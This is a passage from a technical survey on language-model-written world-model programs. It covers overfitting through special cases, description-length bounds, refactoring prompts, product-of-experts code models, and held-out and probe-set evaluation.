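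Grünwald defends the preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples rather than a claim about the world, and says it works even when the process behind the data is very complex. He is responding to critics who object that the world is complex, so there is no reason to expect simple models to be true. In his example, no polynomial matches the true curve exactly, but with few data points a polynomial of low degree still predicts better than one of high degree. Some high-degree polynomial will pass through almost any set of points, so its good fit is no sign that it will predict well.

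The same reasoning applies to R and S. If an agent had stopped in front of an open cell anywhere in the log, R would have been wrong. A program like S can fit a stop at any position, so its success on the log is much weaker evidence that it will predict well.

### An upper limit on the error

The Occam bound makes this reasoning exact. Suppose that the m transitions in a log are independent draws from some distribution, and let a program's error be its chance of mispredicting a new draw from the same distribution. The derivation has three steps:

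1. A program whose error is above ε reproduces all m transitions with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm).
2. The writer chooses a program after seeing the log, so the guarantee must hold for all programs at once. Let δ be the total risk of failure that we accept, and give each program of L bits a share δ × 2^−L of it. By the Kraft inequality, the shares add up to at most δ.
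3. Setting e^(−εm) equal to δ × 2^−L and solving for ε gives the largest error that a program of L bits can plausibly have.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every program that reproduces the log therefore satisfies

error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents this result for the shortest program that fits the data. The argument also covers longer programs, no matter how the writer found them, as long as the code was fixed before anyone saw the log.

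With δ = 0.05 and a log of 1,000 transitions, the bound for R, which has 45 bits, is (31.2 + 3.0) / 1,000, or 3.4 per cent. Each special case adds 11.6 × ln 2 = 8.1 to the numerator, which raises the bound by 0.8 percentage points. A program like S, with a branch for each of the 32 blocked moves in the plain layout, has a bound of 27.5 per cent. At 122 special cases the bound passes 1, and it then gives no information because no error rate exceeds 1. In a larger environment, a program might need 150 special cases to reproduce its log, which would give a bound of 1.23.

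The bound is loose for small logs. With the original 40 transitions, the bound on R's error rate is 85 per cent, although R is exactly right. For S, the bound is 163 per cent. A program with a bound above 100 per cent may still be accurate, but its fit to the log doesn't guarantee that.

Searching directly for the shortest program is infeasible. With an alphabet of 128 characters, there are about 1.2 × 10^21 candidates of ten characters, as Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025) note in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*. They instead had a language model propose programs and kept the one with the fewest errors on held-out validation examples. The tasks included testing whether a number is prime and whether a string is a palindrome. The method often recovered the exact rule from 200 labelled examples and still worked on inputs much longer than those in training. Transformers trained from scratch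 on the same tasks often fitted their training data but failed on longer inputs.

This result fits the idea that a short rule needs few examples, but it is weak evidence for preferring shorter programs, because Singhal and colleagues selected programs by validation error. The Occam bound doesn't explain the result either, since it would require about 29,000 examples to guarantee an error below 5 per cent for a program of 300 characters at 7 bits each. The language model probably did so well with 200 examples because it had already learned algorithms such as primality tests. In a code based on the model's probabilities, a likely program has a short codeword even if its text is long.

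*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) infers programs that predict what other agents will do. In two of its environments, shorter programs tended to predict more accurately, although length did not affect their scores. This correlation could arise because easily predicted behaviour needs less code.

### Where length misleads

With one or two examples, the special case is shorter than the general rule, so a preference for short programs selects it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the intended rule accepts a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If the training data consists of all strings of up to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. Listing these two can take fewer bits than the rule, but the list rejects every longer string of the right form. In Chen's example, a program that prints "2, 3, 5, 7" as fixed text is shorter than one that tests numbers for primality,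 and the primality test gives the shorter program only for a longer sequence. In a world model, this problem affects rare events such as the end of an episode, which a log may contain only once.

A program's length also depends on the language. The wall rule takes 25 bits only because our language has blocks for the new cell and the walls. In characters of Python, the wall rule adds 56 to a program that always moves, and each special case in S adds 57, so the rule is shorter from the first blocked move instead of the third. R and its helper code come to about 300 characters, or 2,400 bits at 8 bits per character. With the same log of 1,000 transitions, the bound for R rises from 3.4 per cent to about 170 per cent, which is useless.

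A theorem shows that, for any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant, roughly the size of an interpreter for one language written in the other. This limit helps only when programs are large. In Chen's example, the difference between 10 lines of Lisp and 1,000 lines of Basic is huge, but 100,010 lines and 101,000 lines are almost the same length. Grünwald warns that for small data sets the choice of program may depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax.

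Someone therefore has to design the encoding. Ferré (2025), whose system *MADIL* uses description length to solve grid puzzles, notes that there is "no standard way to encode models" and proposes his own. The Occam bound is valid for any encoding fixed before seeing the log. An encoding designed afterward could give any chosen program a one-bit codeword, which would make the bound worthless.

Rough measures of length are easy to defeat. The following version of S has four lines, while R has six:

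```python
def S2(state, action):
    pos, walls = state
    if (pos, action) in {((1, 4), "left"), ((1, 7), "left"), ((8, 2), "right"), ((8, 5), "right"), ((3, 8), "up"), ((6, 1), "down")}: return state
    return (target(pos, action), walls)
```

S2 is simpler than R when measured by lines or branches, although it still contains all six positions and actions. A count in bits would include those positions and actions. It must also include any file the program reads and any long string it decodes, because either can hold a table.

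The bound also assumes that transitions are independent, which is seldom true of a real log because each state in a run results from the step before. An agent that spends 1,000 steps in one corner of the grid collects almost no evidence about the other corners, so the effective value of m is much smaller than 1,000. Agents that choose their next experiment based on earlier results also violate the assumption, although this usually makes the log more informative.

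Even when the transitions are independent, the bound applies only to the distribution that produced them. The program that stops the agent at any cell with a coordinate of 0 or 9 may be as short as R. If all the transitions come from the plain layout, the bound gives no information about layouts with interior walls.

Yang and colleagues call a program a shortcut if it fits the training data, is shorter than the intended rule and fails on other data. In one of their examples, each graph has two marked nodes, which lie at opposite points of one ring in the positive cases and on separate rings in the negative cases. Checking whether the nodes are connected gets every training case right and is simpler than the intended rule, but it fails when the nodes are on the same ring and not opposite each other. Preferring short programs makes this kind of error more likely.

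They also trained small transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. Some of the models read the full record of the calculation so far, and others read only the current subproblem. Both kinds were at least 99.6 per cent accurate on records no longer than those in training. On records two to two and a half times as long as the training limit, accuracy fell to 10.6 per cent for the models that read the full record but was still 98.6 per cent for the others. Neural networks don't literally select the shortest description, so the experiment illustrates the theory rather than testing it. The result suggests withholding information that the correct rule doesn't need. In the grid world, a condition that can use only the new cell and the wall set can't refer to position (1, 4).

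### What a richer language adds

Program synthesis research measured the effect of such restrictions before language models became widespread. In syntax-guided synthesis, a tool searches a given grammar for an expression that meets a logical specification. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) tested five tools on 180 problems with six grammars, each containing the previous one, that ranged from simple equalities to arbitrary integer arithmetic. As the grammar grew, each tool failed on more problems that it could solve with a smaller grammar.

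A larger grammar could cause these failures by giving the tool more expressions to search or by including more expressions that fit the examples by accident. To separate the two causes, Padhi and colleagues counted how many rounds of counterexamples one tool needed. In 67 per cent of the cases where a richer grammar slowed the tool down, the number of rounds stayed the same, which suggests that the tool slowed because it had more expressions to search. In 27 per cent the number rose, which they attribute to overfitting. On one problem, the tool needed 19 rounds with the second-smallest grammar, 57 with a middle-sized one and 88 with the largest, although it found exactly the same answer with the last two.

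They also proved that expanding a grammar never reduces the potential for overfitting, which they define as the number of expressions that agree with all the examples but violate the specification. The expanded grammar still contains every such expression from the original. Python's grammar is very large, and it can express S and T, which a language without position constants cannot.

The theorem seems to conflict with the Occam bound, under which a richer language does little harm. Yang and colleagues calculate that making a set of candidates a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the description of each one. But this result applies only to data from the same distribution as the log, and it requires that the intended rule remain short in the richer language and that the chosen program also be short. A language model that repairs code one mismatch at a time doesn't necessarily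 produce a short program.

The tools that Padhi and colleagues studied also had a verifier that checked each candidate against the full specification. It rejected overfitted expressions, and the search went on for another round. A repair loop with only a log has no such check, so it stops at the first program that fits the log, and the planner uses that program even if it is overfitted.

Their remedy was to run a tool with several grammars in parallel, or to interleave the grammars in one search that favours smaller sets of expressions. With the second method, their tool solved more problems than the winner of the relevant track of a 2018 synthesis competition and was on average five times as fast. Most world-model systems described so far let programs use all of Python, and some, such as Rodionov's, rely on prompting the language model to refactor its code.

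## How can a language model be made to prefer simple dynamics code?

Developers who leave Python unrestricted need another way to favor general code. They can penalize program length in the score, ask for simple code in the prompt, or have the language model refactor its program at intervals. Alternatively, they can accept only code of a certain form.

A direct test of whether any of these methods reduces overfitting would have the same language model write programs from a single log, with and without the preference. It would then compare the programs on held-out transitions that were not used to write or repair them. Most published experiments measure something else, such as the score of an agent that plans with the program, so much of the evidence is indirect.

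### A length term in the score

The ordinary repair loop accepts a patch that raises the replay score, but with a length term it accepts one that reduces the total description length of the program plus corrections.

Suppose an ordinary loop has produced a grid-world program with five of S's special cases and one mismatch left. In the encoding from the previous section, a correction that identifies the transition by its position in the log takes 8.3 bits.

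| Patch | Program (bits) | Corrections (bits) | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 8.3 | 86.5 | |
| Add the sixth special case | 89.9 | 0 | 89.9 | Reject |
| Add the wall rule, keep the special cases | 103.2 | 0 | 103.2 | Reject |
| Add the wall rule, delete the special cases | 45.0 | 0 | 45.0 | Accept |

All three patches raise the replay score from 39 to 40, so the ordinary loop would accept any of them. With the length term, the loop accepts only the last, so the language model has to add the rule and delete the old branches in one step. The length term would also have rejected the first five special cases, since each takes 11.6 bits and saves 8.3.

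A length term can also cause a true rule to be rejected. If the log contains only one or two blocked moves, the shortest description is a program in which every move succeeds, plus a list of its errors. A planner using this program will plan routes through walls. Requiring exact replay and using length only to choose among the programs that pass does not help, because the shortest of those is the one that treats the blocked moves as special cases.

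Ferré's MADIL runs a full search of this kind on the ARC puzzles, where the solver sees a few pairs of input and output grids and must produce the output for a new input. Its models combine patterns that describe grids, and Ferré's encoding gives each model a length in bits. The search looks for the model with the smallest total length for the model and the grids encoded with it. Ferré reports that MADIL scored 7 per cent in the 2024 ARC Prize competition, below the methods built on language models, and presents efficiency as its advantage.

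The main drawback of this method is the work of designing the encoding. The competition score measures generalisation, because the solver never sees the output it has to produce. But the score is for the whole system, so it does not show how many more puzzles MADIL would get wrong without the length term.

The closest evidence for code written by a language model is the correlation between program length and accuracy in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*. We cannot infer from this correlation what would happen if a search rewarded short programs.

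### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest method is to ask for simple code in the prompt, as Six and colleagues do in Pinductor, a system for environments that the agent can only partly see. The language model receives a task description, a code interface and ten hand-collected episodes, then writes four functions covering the initial state, transitions, observations and rewards. They instruct it to prefer rules to memorisation, to be parsimonious, and not to refer to particular episodes or steps.

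The ban on mentioning episodes and steps makes sense here because the log contains no hidden states. A special case would have to refer to something else, and an episode number and step number identify each recorded observation exactly. A branch for "episode 3, step 17" could reproduce the observation recorded there but would be useless in a new episode.

Such instructions add a few lines to a prompt, and the language model can ignore them. Pinductor's score does not depend on program length. Two other parts of its design weaken the incentive to write special cases, although Six and colleagues introduced them for other reasons.

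One approach is Pinductor's method of selecting a program. Its likelihood score gives partial credit for an observation close to the recorded one. At the end, Pinductor picks the final model at random from the candidates that score within one standard deviation of the best. A candidate that scores slightly higher by special-casing one awkward step therefore has no advantage over one that doesn't.

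The other is a search for disagreement. Pinductor runs all the transition functions written so far on its guesses at the hidden state and lets them vote on the next state. If n programs vote and v of them choose a given next state, the disagreement is

−(1 / log n) × Σ (v/n) log (v/n),

where the sum runs over the next states that received votes. The value is 0 if all programs agree and 1 if each predicts something different. With five programs, a vote of four against one gives 0.31, and three against two gives 0.42. The contexts with the highest values go into the next repair prompt. They direct the language model to places where the candidates rest on different assumptions, but without the true next state they cannot show which candidate is right.

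Six and colleagues found that performance rose with the capability of the language model and fell as they withheld information about what things in the environment mean. This suggests that the general rules come largely from what the model already knows. Both experiments left the instructions in place, so neither measured what the instructions contribute.

### Repeated refactoring

A standing instruction to keep the code simple competes with the task of fixing the next mismatch. Rodionov's agents for the ARC-AGI-3 games get separate turns in which simplification is the only task. In the agent that Rodionov described in May 2026, a simple controller script schedules the prompts. It sends a refactoring prompt before the agent continues play, after a lost attempt and when progress stalls.

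The July version of the prompts, which Rodionov published in full, shows what the agent has to do. On the first level it receives one short request to simplify. Later it receives four in a row:

1. It looks for places where the model explains observations too literally, and replaces case-by-case behaviour with shared rules that take parameters.
2. It lists every mechanic, object type and state field that looks too specific, and asks of each whether the evidence forces it.
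3. It steps back to the concepts, and tries to state the goal of the game in one sentence and the mechanics in a few.
4. It refactors the planner.

Facts that really do belong to one level go into a separate data structure, outside the rules.

In such a turn, the agent has no mismatch to fix and can work on the whole program. It can therefore add a rule and delete the special cases in one patch, the only patch in the table above that the length term accepted. A replay test then checks the simplified program against every recorded attempt since the first level. Each predicted 64-by-64-cell screen must match the recorded one exactly, and the test shows the agent any predictions that the simplification broke.

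Rodionov also limits where a special case can go. The prompt forbids the agent to load recorded observations into the transition function or the function that draws the screen, so the agent may not build a lookup table from the log. The agent may patch individual frames to reproduce visual details it cannot explain, but only in one designated function, where a reader can find the patches. The test prints a warning whenever this function changes a frame, and the prompt describes each patch as evidence of a missing mechanic. Rodionov relies on the agent to run the test and to obey these rules, because the controller enforces neither.

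On the 25 public games, the May agent scored 58.12 per cent and completed 15 games with GPT-5.5, and scored 41.29 per cent and completed 8 with GPT-5.4. The score combines the levels completed with the number of actions used, relative to people playing for the first time. The agent played each game once, and results varied widely. On one game, it scored 100 per cent with GPT-5.4 but only 57.80 per cent with GPT-5.5.

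These figures describe the whole system. The May paper has no clean ablation, which would mean removing one component while keeping everything else the same. Rodionov had run simpler versions of the agent, but he left out those results because the older test setup had leaks that let an agent look up the games.

Rodionov's July paper adds the missing comparison, between two variants of the agent. Both maintain an executable model under a standing instruction to keep the code as simple as possible, but only one also receives the refactoring prompts. Neither gets the replay test, so the agent has to find its own way to check its simplifications. He ran both variants with two language models at two levels of reasoning effort.

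| Model and effort | Score without refactoring | Score with refactoring | Change | Cost with refactoring, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 33.54 | 30.60 | −2.94 | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 44.72 | 53.10 | +8.38 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.5, high | 51.16 | 58.35 | +7.19 | 2.6 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 69.70 | 73.09 | +3.39 | 2.2 times |

The cost column compares token use weighted by price. Refactoring helped in three settings and hurt in the weakest one. Rodionov thinks the agent in that setting may not yet have had a stable model to simplify.

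The gains are uncertain because each variant played each game only once. With GPT-5.5 at high effort, refactoring raised the score on 14 games, lowered it on nine and left two unchanged. The largest gain on a single game was 68 points and the largest loss was 56. If the 25 games are treated as a sample, the average gain of 7.2 points has a standard error of about 5.6, so it could be due to chance. Refactoring raised the average score in three of the four settings, which is some further evidence that it helps.

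A third variant maintains only a written description of the game, not a program, although it can still run short scripts. With GPT-5.5 it scored 58.85 and 72.51, almost the same as the refactored programs, at less than half the cost. So with this model, maintaining a program without refactoring it lowered the score, and refactoring raised it back by roughly the same amount.

None of these scores counts special cases or tests predictions on held-out transitions. They are evidence about overfitting only because later levels have new layouts and usually extend the earlier mechanics. A model full of special cases from the first level would mispredict on the second and waste actions there, but bad exploration or planning would waste actions too.

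A further variant adds the replay test, fixed interfaces and helper programs. It scored highest in all four settings, beating refactoring alone by 0.6 to 8.6 points, and cost the most. Rodionov had worried beforehand that requiring exact frames might lead the agent to fit incidental visual details. He could not check this, because every variant with the replay test also had the refactoring prompts. We would expect the most special cases from a variant with exact replay and no refactoring, which was not tested.

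Refactoring also starts from whatever model the agent already has. In the May paper, Rodionov suspects that some failures occur because the agent commits early to an incorrect or overly specific model and keeps refining it when it should consider alternatives. The July runs contain likely examples. In one, the variant with refactoring and replay scored 4.76 on a game where it had scored between 47.62 and 100 in the other three settings. In a run he excluded for technical reasons, the agent used 1,008 actions on a first level that people complete in 61.

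As a remedy, he has tried adding a prompt after a lost attempt once the agent has taken more than 50 further actions on a level. In it, he asks the agent what evidence it has overlooked and requires a new hypothesis. With this prompt, the score for GPT-5.5 at extra high effort rose from 74.78 to 82.01, but he had also made the game client faster, so the prompt may not account for the whole gain. He also proposes having several agents build separate models and choosing among them by generality. This would apply the preference for simplicity to the choice between hypotheses, whereas refactoring applies it within a single hypothesis.

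Stronger language models may need less of this help. The variant that keeps only a written description, run with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, completed all 183 public levels in 41 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline. But the games were public before OpenAI released the model, so they may have been in its training data.

### Restricting the form of the code

*PoE-World* and OneLife, the system of Khan and colleagues, build a world model from many small programs instead of repairing one large one. The language model looks at a short stretch of the log, often a single transition, and proposes several explanations of what changed, each of which becomes a separate program. An optimiser then weights each program by how well it predicts the rest of the log.

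In *PoE-World*, the pieces are called experts, and each sets one attribute, such as vertical speed, of one type of object. The experiments use Atari games, in which an object detector turns every frame into a list of objects. Suppose the player's speed changes while the player touches both a ladder and an unidentified object. The language model writes one expert in which the ladder causes the change and another in which the other object does, and later transitions show which predicts better.

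The prompt for this step limits what an expert can refer to. It forbids explanations that mention an object's identification number. It documents an object's type and speed and a function that tests whether two objects touch, but it lists no coordinate attributes. A language model restricted to these terms could hardly write the special cases in program S.

An expert's effect can still be copied from the data. One published expert applies when the player stands on a platform and jumps to the right. It sets the player's vertical speed over the next frames to a fixed list of values that begins −6, −7, −4, taken from the demonstration rather than computed from a formula for gravity. Because its condition is general, the expert still works on every platform.

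To combine the experts, *PoE-World* turns each one into a probability distribution. An expert whose condition holds puts most of the probability on the value it sets and a little on the others. If the condition does not hold, all values are equally likely. The prediction for an attribute is the product

p(value) ∝ p₁(value)^θ₁ × p₂(value)^θ₂ × …,

where θᵢ is the weight of expert i. An expert with weight 0 has no influence, since any number to the power 0 is 1. The optimiser chooses the weights that make the recorded observations most probable, minus a penalty equal to the sum of the weights. The system then deletes every expert whose weight is below 0.01.

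The six blocked moves in the grid log show what this does to special cases. Assume that the agent can only stay or move, that an expert gives its own answer a probability of 0.9, and that no other expert applies to these moves. With weight θ, the recorded outcome then has probability 9^θ / (9^θ + 1). For an expert that applies to n logged transitions and is right each time, the optimiser minimises

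n × ln(1 + 9^−θ) + θ,

and the minimum lies where 9^θ = n ln 9 − 1.

| Experts available | Weights after fitting | Probability of each recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Six special cases | 0.08 each | 0.54 |
| The wall rule | 1.14 | 0.92 |
| Both | 1.14 for the rule, 0 for each special case | 0.92 |

If the rule is among the experts, the special cases get weight 0 and the system deletes them, because a unit of weight on the rule improves six predictions and a unit on a special case improves only one, for the same penalty. If the language model never proposed the rule, the special cases keep small weights, and the model assigns barely more than 50% probability even to the moves it has seen. The system can't distinguish these special cases from a true rule that applied only once.

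*PoE-World* applies a stricter filter to constraints, which the language model writes in addition to experts. Constraints describe physically possible scenes, for example that a player on a rope must be centred on it. The system deletes any constraint that accounts for less than 1 per cent of the observations. This sets a minimum for branch support, the number of transitions that a piece of code is needed to explain. The agent's planning succeeded in five of nine attempts at one game with the constraints and two of nine without them. The accuracy of its predictions barely changed.

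The resulting programs are long. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player climbs ladders and jumps over skulls to reach a key, *PoE-World* produced more than 4,000 lines and WorldCoder fewer than 100, each with a budget of 20 dollars in model calls per run. The short program let the player fly around the map, so choosing the program with fewer lines would have meant choosing the worse model. A two-part code also includes the bits needed to correct a program's errors, and the short program makes far more errors, as the table below shows.

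The table gives the share of moving objects' attributes that each program predicted correctly. The demonstration contains fewer than 1,000 frames. The altered level rearranges the platforms and ladders and adds enemies.

| Program | Demonstration | 1,000 random frames, original level | 1,000 random frames, altered level |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCoder | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| *PoE-World* | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

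The restricted form is ahead by 0.18 in every column, and both programs lose 0.17 between the demonstration and the random frames of the same level. The small experts therefore made the model more accurate overall but did not shrink this gap. The gap is a possible sign of overfitting, but part of it may arise because random frames are harder to predict than the demonstration.

The altered level better tests whether the code generalizes, because the system had no demonstration of it. The agent reached the key there in four of nine attempts, compared with five of nine on the original level. It never reached the key with WorldCoder's model. The method requires model calls, about eight hours per run, and a reliable list of objects. The developers had to fix the object detector by hand for each game.

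OneLife also multiplies weighted predictions, but only those of the laws whose preconditions hold. The optimiser changes a law's weight only on transitions where the law made a prediction. Khan and colleagues use one general prompt to write the laws, and their data come from a single episode of a survival game with random events.

According to Khan and colleagues, the fitting drives the weights of invalid laws towards zero. But a special case is usually valid. If a law applied once and was right, the log contains no evidence against it, and the loss function in their paper has no penalty that would keep its weight low. Dividing the code into laws would not fix program S either, because its six special cases and its last line would become seven laws.

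The form allows a precondition to name a coordinate, but none of the six laws printed in the paper does so. Two of them are instead too general, with preconditions that are always true. One makes every skeleton wander at random, and the other makes every skeleton stand still. The weights determine how much each law counts in the prediction.

To test the finished models, Khan and colleagues wrote short scripted scenarios that cover the game's mechanics. For each step, the model ranked 7 to 11 candidate next states, one of them the true state and the others altered to break a rule of the game. They also counted the edits needed to turn the predicted state into the true one.

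| Method | True state ranked first | Mean reciprocal rank | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, weights fitted as in *PoE-World* | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, no fitted weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife's laws and fitting | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the true state's rank, so a perfect score is 1. The last two rows use the same laws and differ only in the fitted weights, so they are the closest thing to a controlled test of this filter on data outside the log. Fitting improved the ranking by 5.7 percentage points, so the weights did help separate good laws from bad ones, but it slightly worsened the number of edits.

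WorldCoder's result is weak evidence about the form of the code, because WorldCoder assumes a deterministic environment and this one is random. Even the best model failed to rank the true state first in more than four out of five cases. The scenarios cover every achievement in the game, but a single episode may not have reached all of them. Part of the failure may therefore come from missing evidence, which a preference for simple code cannot supply.

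## Which transitions should be held out, and what does passing them show?

Preferring short programs makes general rules more likely, but it does not confirm that a particular program contains them. Testing that requires held-out transitions, which are not used to write or repair the code. How much a good score shows depends on how far these transitions differ from the log. If a held-out transition also occurs in the log, the lookup table T predicts it as well as R does, so a correct prediction is no evidence of general rules.

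### Five ways to keep data apart

The table lists five kinds of held-out data, from least to most strict. For each, it gives a wrong program that could still get a perfect score in the grid world.

| Held-out data | A wrong program that can still get full marks |
|---|---|
| Random transitions | The lookup table T, if the held-out transitions also occur in the log |
| Whole runs | Special cases for all 32 blocked moves along the border |
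| Whole layouts or levels | R with an extra line that stops the agent at any cell with a coordinate of 9 |
| Larger scales | A program without the rule for some rare object |
| A probe set | A program whose special cases happen to include the probes |

The easiest method is to shuffle the log and set some transitions aside. This works if each transition occurs only once. But an agent that always starts in the same cell records the same first steps many times, and shuffling puts copies of them in both the held-out set and the rest of the log. Consecutive steps also share most of their state, so a held-out step may differ by a single cell from one that wasn't held out.

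Holding out whole runs removes the overlap between neighbouring steps. Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this for four Atari games in *Mind-Studio*. A language model wrote one program per game from selected steps and a file describing the objects, actions and layout. They scored each program on the trajectories used to write it and on a separate session in which a random policy chose the actions. There, their programs predicted better than *PoE-World* in three games and worse in the fourth. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the player's screen position exactly. Enemies and items are not scored, so special-cased enemy behaviour would not lower the score.

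Two runs through the same layout still visit many of the same cells, so a stricter test holds out whole layouts, levels or tasks. The data for PatchWorld contain three runs of each task, and Bai and colleagues kept all three on the same side of the split. Even so, an average of 33 per cent of the test transitions across the seven environments start from an observation and action that also occur in the training data. The share is 87 per cent for the maze and zero for the online shop.

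A lookup table, with every missing entry counted as zero, scored 0.32 on average on the test transitions but 0.87 in the maze, more than the 0.80 of the program that PatchWorld wrote without stored text. A high score in the maze is therefore weak evidence that a program has learned how the maze works. Scoring only the test transitions that are absent from the training data would be more informative.

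Changing the scale reveals rules that hold only for the sizes in the log. In a 20 by 20 grid, some of S's special cases become false. Its branch for (8, 2) still stops an agent from moving right, although (9, 2) is now an open cell. The branches for the left and lower edges remain true because those walls have not moved.

On any held-out data, we can score single steps or let the program predict a long sequence from its own outputs, and the two results can conflict. In *VisualPatchWorld*, Bai and Xiong (2026) write programs for robot control and fit the programs' constants to minimise the error over several steps, because a program can predict single steps well and still be useless for planning. Their tests use new starting positions and goals but the same four control tasks, so the results apply to new situations within those tasks.

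### The three grid programs on new data

Suppose we record 20 more transitions on another walk through the plain layout, of which 16 are open moves and 4 are blocked. Six of the open moves and three of the blocked ones are already in the log. We then record 100 transitions in a new layout with interior walls. Fifteen of these are blocked, and none of the 15 has a combination of position and action that appears in S.

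| Test data | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain layout, all 20 | 20 | 19 | 9 |
| Plain layout, the 11 not in the log | 11 | 10 | 0 |
| New layout, all 100 | 100 | 85 | 0 |
| New layout, the 85 open moves | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| New layout, the 15 blocked moves | 15 | 0 | 0 |

T is correct only on the nine repeated transitions. It has no entries for the new layout because its keys include the wall set. A lookup table is therefore easy to detect by testing it on any transition that isn't a repeat.

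S is harder to catch. It scores 95 per cent in the plain layout, but it gets three of the four blocked moves right only because the log already contained them. The fourth is new, and S gets it wrong. In the new layout its six special cases don't help, and it scores 85 per cent, the same as a program that always moves the agent.

The overall score also depends on how many walls the agent meets. If only two of the 100 moves had been blocked, S would have scored 98 per cent with no change to its code. We should therefore report a separate score for each kind of event, along with the number of new transitions behind it. In the grid world, the kinds are open and blocked moves. In other environments, we can define them by action and type of outcome, as PatchWorld does when selecting examples for its prompts.

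Scoring each event separately matters even more if a planner uses the program. A search for the shortest route in S will go through a wall whenever that saves steps, so the planner encounters S's errors far more often than a random walk would.

The counts also limit what a perfect score proves. R got all 15 blocked moves right. If we treat them as independent draws, a program that mispredicts a share ε of blocked moves would get all 15 right with probability (1 − ε)^15, which is 5 per cent for ε = 0.18. So with 95 per cent confidence, we can rule out only error rates above 18 per cent on blocked moves. For the 85 open moves, the limit is 3.5 per cent.

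### Probe sets and the memorizer test

A probe set gives rare events the same weight as common ones. Its designer lists the branches of the true dynamics and constructs at least one state for each. In the grid world, the target cell can be open, a border wall or an interior wall, and there are four actions, so 12 probes in a layout with interior walls cover every combination. If none of them uses a position and action listed in S, R gets 12 right, S gets four and T gets none. The program that stops the agent only at coordinates 0 and 9 gets eight right and fails the four interior-wall probes.

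Schwoebel and colleagues used a probe set to test a program that can only memorise. Their simulated software project has counts of waiting tasks, shipped tasks, technical debt and bugs. Shipping a task raises the debt and then adds a quarter of the debt, rounded down, to the bugs. Other actions remove bugs or debt, but neither count can fall below zero. The ten probes include cases with an empty task list, cases with counts close to zero, and cases that test the interaction between debt and bugs.

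The memorizer is a nearest-neighbour model. It finds the logged transition most similar to the given state and action and predicts the same outcome. After 10,000 transitions from random play, it exactly predicted all eight test rollouts, whose actions came from the same random policy. A developer who looked only at rollouts would have accepted it, but it was right on the probes three times out of ten.

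| Predictor | What it received | Probes at normal scale | Ten times larger | A hundred times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesized program | The written rules | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Neural network | 10,000 transitions | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Nearest-neighbour memorizer | 10,000 transitions | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Language model predicting each step itself | The written rules | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

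The experiment shows that exact rollouts can come from memory. It doesn't show that synthesized code learns rules from data, because the program in the first row was written from the rules as text, without any transitions. In a fairer comparison, the language model saw only transitions. Its programs scored 0.43 on the probes, about the same as a neural network with the same data (0.40) and better than the memorizer (0.17). With values ten times larger, the programs still scored 0.43 and the other two scored zero. The programs contained some rules that carry over to larger numbers, but they failed more than half of the probes.

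A larger language model, with 30 billion parameters, did no better. It reproduced about 90 per cent of the logged transitions, the most of any model in the comparison, but scored 0.33 on the probes. Schwoebel and colleagues conclude that random play doesn't contain enough information to determine the rule. Their finding that 1,000 random transitions include almost the same distinct examples as 100 supports this. But the log contradicts a program that mispredicts a tenth of it, so some of the failure must come from how the model used the data.

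A probe set is strict only if it includes states that the log lacks. In another comparison by Schwoebel and colleagues, over two simulated environments, the same kind of memorizer got every probe right at normal scale, probably because its 10,000 transitions already covered them. It again scored zero at ten times the scale, and a planner using it earned 5.7 points, compared with 7.5 using the correct program. Before trusting a probe set, a developer can run a lookup table on it. If the table scores well, the probes are too close to the log.

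Probes also find errors that a weaker acceptance test misses. In this system, a program passes if it runs without errors and keeps certain quantities within limits, such as never letting a count go negative. Four language models wrote 48 programs from the rules, and all 48 passed this test, but their average accuracy on the probes ranged from 0.85 to 1.00 across models.

A developer who has only a log can't design probes for every branch, because that requires knowing the true rules. The developer can instead look for states where plausible rules predict different outcomes. Schwoebel and colleagues tried this with 108 candidate versions of the project's rules, treating five of them in turn as the true one. Choosing each action to rule out as many candidates as possible identified the true version after 11.2 transitions on average. Random actions took 14.7 and never identified the true version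 in two of the five cases within the budget. In those two cases, debt affects bugs only once it is large, and random play rarely lets it grow that far.

Each probe also needs a correct answer. If the environment is available, the developer can run the action there. If not, they can use the majority answer from several programs. In a test with 30 stored programs, the majority was right on every probe, so any program that disagreed with it was wrong. Schwoebel and colleagues warn that this method fails if the programs make the same mistake. Programs repaired on the same log are likely to do so, because if the log contains few examples of a rule, most of them may lack the rule and agree on the wrong answer.

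### When a validation set becomes part of the log

Held-out data lose their value once they influence the program, as happens to the validation data in PatchWorld. Bai and colleagues assign 60 per cent of each environment's tasks to training, 20 per cent to validation and 20 per cent to testing. The language model writes the first program from the training data, but the repair loop then shows it mismatches from the validation data and scores each patch on the same data.

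In Bai and colleagues' repair process, the prompt contains the answers to as many as 16 validation transitions per round, so the language model could improve the validation score by writing special cases for them. With the main language model, repair lasted 6.9 rounds on average, which exposes up to about 110 validation transitions per environment. Bai and colleagues describe the validation data as held out because a patch that only memorises training transitions cannot improve the score there, but this doesn't rule out special cases for the validation transitions in the prompt. Only the test data, which they reserve for their final results, remain independent.

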